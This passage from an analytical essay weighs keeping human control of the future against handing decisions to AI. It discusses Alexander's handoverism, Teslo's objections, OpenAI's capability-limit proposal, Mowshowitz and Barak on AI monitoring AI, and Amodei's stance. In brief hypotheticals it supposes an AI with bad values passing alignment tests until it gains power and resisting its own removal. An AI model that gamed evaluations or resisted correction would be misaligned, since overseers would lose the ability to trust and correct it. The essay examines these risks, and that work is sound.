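which is more than 60 if *p* is above 0.5. Now add a limit that rules out the worst results, so that a bad future is worth 50 instead of 20. The expected value becomes

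*100p + 50(1 − p) = 50 + 50p*

and change beats freezing if *p* is above 0.2.

| Chance that change goes well | Freeze | Open change | Change within a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 28 | 55 |
| 20% | 60 | 36 | 60 |
| 40% | 60 | 52 | 70 |
| 50% | 60 | 60 | 75 |
| 80% | 60 | 84 | 90 |

Someone who thinks change has a 40% chance of going well should reject open change but accept change within the limit. The limit helps most when people are pessimistic. It adds only 6 points to open change when the chance is 80%, but 27 points when it is 10%, although at 10% freezing values is better than either.

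The example assumes that the limit always works and has no drawbacks. If it also rules out some of the best futures, so that a good result is worth 90 instead of 100, limited change is better than a freeze only if *p* is above 0.25, up from 0.2. Open change is then better than limited change if *p* is above 0.75. If the limit hinders learning, as critics of the long reflection fear, it might also reduce *p*. A fall from 0.4 to 0.15 would lower the value of limited change from 70 to 57.5, which is worse than freezing.

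Hanson's objection can weaken the case for limited change even more. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the authority enforcing the limit becomes a permanent tyranny with a value of 10. The expected value is then *42 + 40p*, and *p* must be above 0.45 for limited change to beat a freeze. That is only slightly below the threshold of 0.5 with no limit. Much therefore depends on whether people can enforce the limit without giving anyone too much power.

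The calculation also assumes that one scale can measure every future, and that people should maximise the expected score on it. Someone who thinks human extinction is forbidden whatever the benefits would reject it. Others would dispute the numbers. The governments of 1800 might have scored a freeze of their own values at 95, and open change would then have needed a 94% chance of success, and change within the limit a 90% chance. The uploaded minds would probably score the end of the mind-copying story far above 20. A limit is easiest to defend where both scales put the same future near the bottom, as they probably would for a world of constant suffering or one in which nobody is conscious.

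## Keeping human control or handing decisions to AI

Someone would have to enforce any limit on change for a very long time, and a machine might do that more reliably than any government. Some people who work on AI would go further and let machines decide the direction of civilisation too. Humans would survive this handover, unlike the replacement that Shiller defends, and might live very comfortably. They would also choose it, whereas gradual disempowerment could happen without anyone choosing it. Opponents of handover think humans would still lose something important.

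### Control as a safeguard and control for its own sake

People may value human control at least partly for itself, or only as a safeguard for other things, such as health and freedom from cruelty. To see which view someone holds, suppose an AI governs the world wisely and kindly, and people live at least as well in every respect except control as they would under the best possible human government. Someone who values control for itself will think people should still be deciding where their civilisation goes, while someone who values it only as a safeguard will think nothing is missing.

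If human control is only a safeguard, the case for it depends on evidence about whether an AI's values are good. Suppose that a future under human control is worth 60, a future under an AI with good values is worth 95, and a future under an AI with bad values is worth 5. Handover then has the higher expected value if the chance that the AI's values are good is above about 61%. If human control is also worth 15 points in itself, the chance has to be above about 78%. Valuing control for itself therefore doesn't rule out a handover, unless no benefit could justify losing control.

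Kwame Nkrumah, who led Ghana to independence, said that his people preferred "self-government with danger to servitude in tranquillity". That sounds like valuing control for itself, though people who wanted independence also had ordinary reasons to distrust their rulers, since colonial governments were seldom benevolent.

A voter in a country of a hundred million already has almost no influence on the country's direction. An AI government that let her choose her own work, friends and religion would take very little power from her personally. But she would no longer belong to a group that can change its rulers and its aims. Whether that is a great loss probably depends on how much she identifies with the group, and people differ widely on this.

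It may also matter who does something, even if the result is the same. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, an essay against handover, Zhou (2026) describes a friend who asked the AI model Claude to optimise a computer-assisted speedrun of *Pokémon Blue*, a game he had never speedrun. After a couple of days of prompting, he had a world record. The record is real, but he did not acquire the skill that usually makes a record worth having. By contrast, hardly anyone who receives a vaccine cares whether a human discovered it. Governing resembles both cases. People want the drains to work whoever plans them, but some also want to decide for themselves how they live together.

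### Government as a service

The essayist Scott Alexander defends handing control to AI in "Against Against Handover" (October 2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Alexander distinguishes this position from successionism, the view that AI should rule the Earth even at humans' expense. In what Alexander calls handoverism, humans still put their own interests first, but putting aligned AIs in control may be the best way to serve those interests. He finds this view plausible.

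Alexander treats government as a service that can be automated. On this view, people want honest courts and safe bridges, and if machines could provide them more cheaply and with less corruption, insisting on human officials would be wasteful.

The argument works well for bridges. But governments also decide whether to build a bridge or a library, and the better choice depends partly on what the residents care about. An AI could ask them, or predict what they would want after long thought, as in coherent extrapolated volition. If it asks and does what they say, they are still in control and the AI is acting as a very capable civil service. If it overrules them for their own good, it is doing more than providing a service. A government that nobody can dismiss is also much less like a company, because customers can usually dismiss a company that serves them badly.

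Alexander describes five forms of handover, which Parekh lists as Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Kemalism is the ideology of Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. The Turkish army long saw itself as the guardian of his secular republic and overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980. A night-watchman state only protects people from violence, theft and fraud. If the names carry their ordinary meanings, the five forms would divide power roughly as follows.

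| Form | What people would keep | Whether they could take the rest back |
|---|---|---|
| Kemalist AI, a guardian that intervenes when politics threatens certain basic principles | Ordinary elections and most laws | Only if the guardian does not treat its own removal as a threat |
| President Claude, an AI in the highest executive office | The vote, the legislature and the courts | Yes, if soldiers and officials would obey the result of an election |
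| Parliament of Angels, several benevolent AIs that debate and vote | Whatever the parliament leaves alone | Only if people appoint the members and can dismiss them |
| Night Watchman, an AI that only keeps the peace | Nearly everything except security | Probably not, because the AI would be stronger than anyone who tried |
| God, an AI free to arrange the world | Whatever the AI chooses to leave them | Only if the AI agrees |

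How much an AI decides is separate from how easily people could remove it. The night watchman AI would have the narrowest job, but it might be nearly as hard to remove as a godlike AI, because keeping the peace everywhere requires overwhelming force. An AI president would make many more decisions, but voters might be able to replace it after four years. If they could do so in practice, its authority would be temporary, and the arrangement would hardly count as a handover.

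Being able to take power back changes the earlier calculation. If people had a 50% chance of removing an AI with bad values and returning to human control, a bad handover would be worth 32.5 instead of 5. For someone who values control only as a safeguard, handover would then be better if the chance of good values were above 44%, down from 61%. But the 44% threshold is too low if it assumes that all AIs are equally easy to remove. An AI with bad values would probably be harder to remove, because it would have strong reasons to resist, while one with good values might step down when asked.

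People who hand decisions to AI might also keep the right to govern but lose the ability. If machines ran every court and power station for three generations, a parliament could vote to end the arrangement and find that nobody knew how to do the work. To keep the handover reversible, some people would have to keep practising that work, much as airline pilots practise landing by hand. This training would cost money every year, and it would look more wasteful the longer the machines did well.

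In the form called God, the AI would be free to revise its own aims, so values would not have to be locked in. But the people living under it would have no more control over the direction of civilisation than if someone had fixed it permanently.

### Teslo on consent

For the fifth form, Alexander assumes that people have built a godlike AI and determined "to our own satisfaction" that it is fully aligned. In that case he would rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity, asking it only to "arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo (2026) quotes the passage in *Handing over humanity* and asks how anyone could determine that an AI is fully aligned.

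Her doubt is reasonable, because a test is informative only if AIs with bad values tend to fail it. Suppose an AI is as likely to have good values as bad ones, good ones always pass the test, and 20% of bad ones do. Passing then raises the chance of good values from 50% to 83%. But an AI capable of governing the world may also be able to recognise a test and behave well until it has power. If 90% of bad ones pass, passing raises the chance only to 53%, so people could be satisfied with the result despite having learned almost nothing from it.

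Teslo, a scientist and writer, further objects that even if the test were perfect, the promised utopia would seem more like a dystopia. In the usual optimistic picture, people are well looked after in a civilisation whose direction "is no longer ours to decide". She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have consented to the arrangement. She also says its supporters take it almost for granted that human labour will be permanently displaced, and have no satisfying account of how people would remain useful to one another.

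Consent could in principle come from a worldwide referendum, but it is unclear how large a majority would be enough. If 60% of people voted for handover, the other 40% could not opt out of an authority that covers the whole planet. People born later would have had no vote. By Jefferson's reasoning, no earlier generation could bind them, so the arrangement would have to lapse unless they renewed it. The form called God seems to rule out a renewal vote unless the AI chose to hold one and accept the result.

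Even unanimous consent might not justify an irreversible handover of decisions to AI. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that a man's freedom does not include the freedom to sell himself into slavery, because he would be giving up the freedom that justifies letting him choose. An irreversible handover would also leave people unable to change their minds, even if the AI cared for them and treated them nothing like a slave owner would. Mill's argument rests on this feature, not on cruelty. It would not persuade someone who values freedom only for its results.

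Alexander's supporters can reply that Teslo asks more of machines than of existing governments. Nobody alive today consented to the adoption of the American constitution, and most people in history have lived under rulers they could not remove. That is true, but people have generally seen gaining the power to remove their rulers as progress. To give it up for good, they would need strong reasons to think they could not get the same benefits while keeping it.

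Teslo estimates, according to Parekh, that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of handoverism, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside them. She had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she wrote, and her figure comes from conversations rather than a survey. "Some version" also covers very different attitudes, including resignation. One man who builds AI told her that rule by a benevolent machine was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option after superintelligence and that it was much better than everyone dying.

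### Inevitability

Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, thinks this resignation is widespread. In an October lecture, reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that the AI industry had largely accepted a future in which machines take increasing control of companies and governing bodies. He argued that people in the industry accept this future because they feel it is inevitable, not because they think it is good, and he urged his audience to reject the idea. He published a version of the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), noting that the views were his own and not necessarily OpenAI's. He also observed that officials will probably make much of AI policy while responding to successive emergencies, such as the software vulnerabilities that AI systems were finding that month.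 Long-term questions could then go unanswered because nobody had time for them.

Believing that something is inevitable can help to make it happen. Suppose five companies would each prefer that nobody build a machine able to rule the world, but would rather build it themselves than let a rival do so. All five will build it if each expects the others to, but none will if each is sure that the others will stop. So if all five go ahead, that does not show that any of them wanted to hand over control, or that they could not have avoided it.

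Some AI companies may want to be made to stop. Teslo told a *New York Times* reporter that some people who build AI want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a collection of arguments with commentary, includes her remark and a less hopeful one from an OpenAI employee who writes as "roon". He says that for decades the most successful organisations have been those that committed most to machines, and that organisations end up giving more of themselves to AI whatever they set out to do. If he is right, companies that agreed to stop would soon face a new competitor that had not. An agreement would therefore have to cover newcomers, which is a reason to involve governments.

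### A limit relative to people

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI moved partway towards Ball's position. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that AI should empower people as much as possible and leave them in control. They gave this as a reason both to keep building AI and "to place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They want to preserve individual agency, freedom and humanity's control over its own future, which suggests they value control for more than its results.

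Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, summarises the proposal in a short commentary with the same title, *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026). He quotes the principles that there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each successive capability threshold. Downes sees this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

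His criticism may be too harsh, depending on how "relative to people" works in practice. People who use AI can do more than people who don't. Suppose the rule lets an AI be up to three times as capable as people helped by the best permitted AI, and these people are half as capable as the AI helping them.

1. An AI with a capability of 10 brings the people who use it up to 5.
2. The limit is three times that, so developers may build an AI with a capability of 15.
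3. The new AI brings people up to 7.5, and the limit rises to 22.5.

The limit grows by half each time, without end. Comparing machines with people working unaided would keep the limit fixed, but it might forbid systems that people could supervise safely with the help of other machines. A limit also gives little protection if it can rise faster than people adapt to the last increase.

Another difficulty is measuring the abilities that matter most for control, such as persuading officials or running an army. According to Downes, OpenAI refers to a measure called perplexity, which tracks how well a language model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower figure is better. Skill at predicting text is indirect evidence of the abilities that matter for control. Two systems with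 the same perplexity could differ greatly in those abilities if only one had tools and permission to act.

Still, the proposal differs from both a permanent ban and a handover. It constrains a capability instead of an outcome such as human survival, and it can be revised. But the people who revise it would hold much of the power that the rule is meant to keep widely shared. If developers set the thresholds and also judge whether their own safeguards are sufficient, Downes has a point. Altman and Brockman write that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. But competition also gives each company a reason to go past the limit first, so the limit would have to apply to all of them.

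### Whether there is a stable alternative

Zvi Mowshowitz opposes handing control to AI but doubts that his allies have a plan. As far as he can tell, every alternative they suggest either involves something worse or is too unstable to last. The only exception he knows of is not building superintelligent AI. He thinks most AI companies and their leaders know that people don't want a handover, but that they have nothing better to offer and hope somebody will work out a solution, perhaps with help from AI.

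The instability he fears could come from the same competition that drives gradual disempowerment. If one army waits for a general to approve each decision and its enemy lets an AI decide in a second, the first army has to change its procedure or lose. Similar choices by companies and states could remove people from most decisions, even if everyone had promised to keep them in charge.

Mowshowitz considers a detailed proposal for keeping humans in control, by the computer scientist Boaz Barak. Humans would use AI to monitor and control other AI. Aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and use that lead to keep them too weak to endanger the world. Barak thinks this would fail on the current path because capabilities are growing too fast. Success would require limiting how fast AI improves, and Barak has no good way to choose or enforce a limit. Mowshowitz praises the proposal, but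 he takes it as confirmation that there is no real plan.

Refusing to build superintelligence has a similar weakness, because a worldwide ban would have to hold for as long as anyone could build it. A body strong enough to enforce the ban might itself become dangerous, which is the difficulty Hanson saw in the long reflection. Mowshowitz can reply that a ban is easier to check, because inspectors can look for enormous computing centres, but nobody can easily tell whether a human official is still deciding or just signing what a machine recommends. How much easier depends on how much computing power superintelligence will need.

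His objection does not show that people should give up control now, even if no arrangement can keep them in control for ever. An arrangement that lasted fifty years would give people time to learn how to test a machine's values and to find out whether they still wanted to be in charge. They could then hand over power if they had good reason to, but they might never be able to reverse a handover made at the start. This argument for waiting would not hold if waiting were itself very dangerous, for instance because a less careful developer would probably seize control in the meantime.

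Mowshowitz also points out that nobody objects to every transfer of decisions to AI. Anyone who asks an AI to write a program lets it make hundreds of small choices. Opponents of handover need to say which decisions people should keep, and "major" is a vague criterion. A thousand minor decisions about which news stories to show or which applicants to interview can shape a society more than a single law.

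### Amodei's denial

On 25 November 2026, the news site Axios reported that AI executives were pushing back against a common view inside Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI and that it was absurd to suggest he did. He said he had argued in hundreds of pages of essays that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) reproduces his reply.

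Mowshowitz, who follows Amodei's statements closely, confirms that this has been Amodei's consistent public view. The closest he found to a contrary statement was a 2023 slide, which he doubts received full corporate approval. He also thinks that "top AI executives" in the Axios story largely refers to a claim OpenAI often spreads. OpenAI is Anthropic's rival and has a commercial reason to portray it as eager to give up human control, though the portrayal could still be true.

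In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Williams adds that handoverism is a mainstream view among effective altruists, who have strongly influenced the company. Parekh mentions that Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a 2025 interview that he expected a "handoff". Parekh calls Amodei ambiguous because Amodei once named the Culture novels, in which machines look after humans, as the closest picture of a good future.

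This is some evidence about the company but weak evidence about Amodei. Colleagues can disagree, and expecting a handoff is different from favouring one. Someone can also admire a fictional society without wanting the way it came about. But his reply as quoted leaves room for some kinds of handover. If a legitimate democratic process put an AI in charge, democracy would have governed AI up to that point, but people would have no say afterwards. To rule this out, Amodei would have to say whether a majority may give away the power to reverse its own decision.

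Garrison Lovely, a journalist, argues that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build machines that can replace human labour, whereas companies only ask the public how to adjust them. Anthropic once invited about 1,000 Americans to help revise the constitution for Claude, a document meant to guide the model's moral conduct, but the company decided which suggestions to use. In February Amodei said that representative governments might have some input into that constitution, but not yet, because legislatures are so slow. In September he told CBS that a combination of democratically elected governments might oversee the technology, which would be "the work of years". He has also written that extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027.

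If both of Amodei's forecasts are right, the oversight he wants would arrive after the technology that most needs it. Lovely's point about timing therefore holds even if Amodei is sincere. In the same month as the CBS interview, Amodei argued for creating the ability to slow AI progress deliberately, which would help close the gap if governments and rival companies took part.

Lovely goes too far when he treats the lack of a vote as enough to condemn the whole project, since nobody voted on whether to invent the printing press or the internet. His comparison with nuclear weapons is better, because few people would let a private inventor decide how much say governments should have over them. The case for leaving the first decision to whoever builds a technology weakens as its effects become greater and harder to reverse.

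### What a poll could show

Williams calls handover extremely unpopular with the general public, and a poll could test this. Suppose that in a random sample of 2,000 Americans, 70% wanted humans to make all major decisions and 70% opposed legal rights for AI. The margin of error would be about two percentage points, so sampling error could not explain majorities this large.

Such a poll would be good evidence that a handover today would lack the consent of most Americans. It would also suggest that the people Teslo met in San Francisco are unusual. But it could not show why people answered as they did. Someone who wants humans to make all major decisions may value self-government for itself, or may just doubt that machines are competent. Ten years of excellent service from machines might change the minds of only those who doubted their competence. Pollsters could distinguish the two groups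 by asking whether people would still want humans to decide if the AI had proved wiser and kinder than any human government.

Americans are also only about 4% of the world's population, and a handover to a single AI would affect everyone. People elsewhere might answer differently, since the World Values Survey has found a widening gap between countries' values. Even a unanimous worldwide poll would include only people now alive, none of whom has experienced the future they were asked about.

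Present people may reasonably refuse to live under a machine they do not trust, just as they may refuse any other ruler. Their survey answers therefore have authority over whether to hand over power in their own lifetimes, but not over people in 2300, who might know far more about machines and want something else. We are not bound by the opinions of people in 1800 either. If later people came to prefer an AI government after open debate, and could still reverse their choice, the survey would give them no reason to refuse it.

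Another difficulty with a majority against legal rights for AI is that the beings whose rights are in question could not answer the poll. Refusing machines rights harms none of them if none is conscious. But if some became conscious, the majority would have judged a case in which it had an interest and the other side had no voice. People who want humans to stay in charge do not have to deny machines all protection, because a human government could forbid anyone to make a conscious machine suffer without letting it vote.
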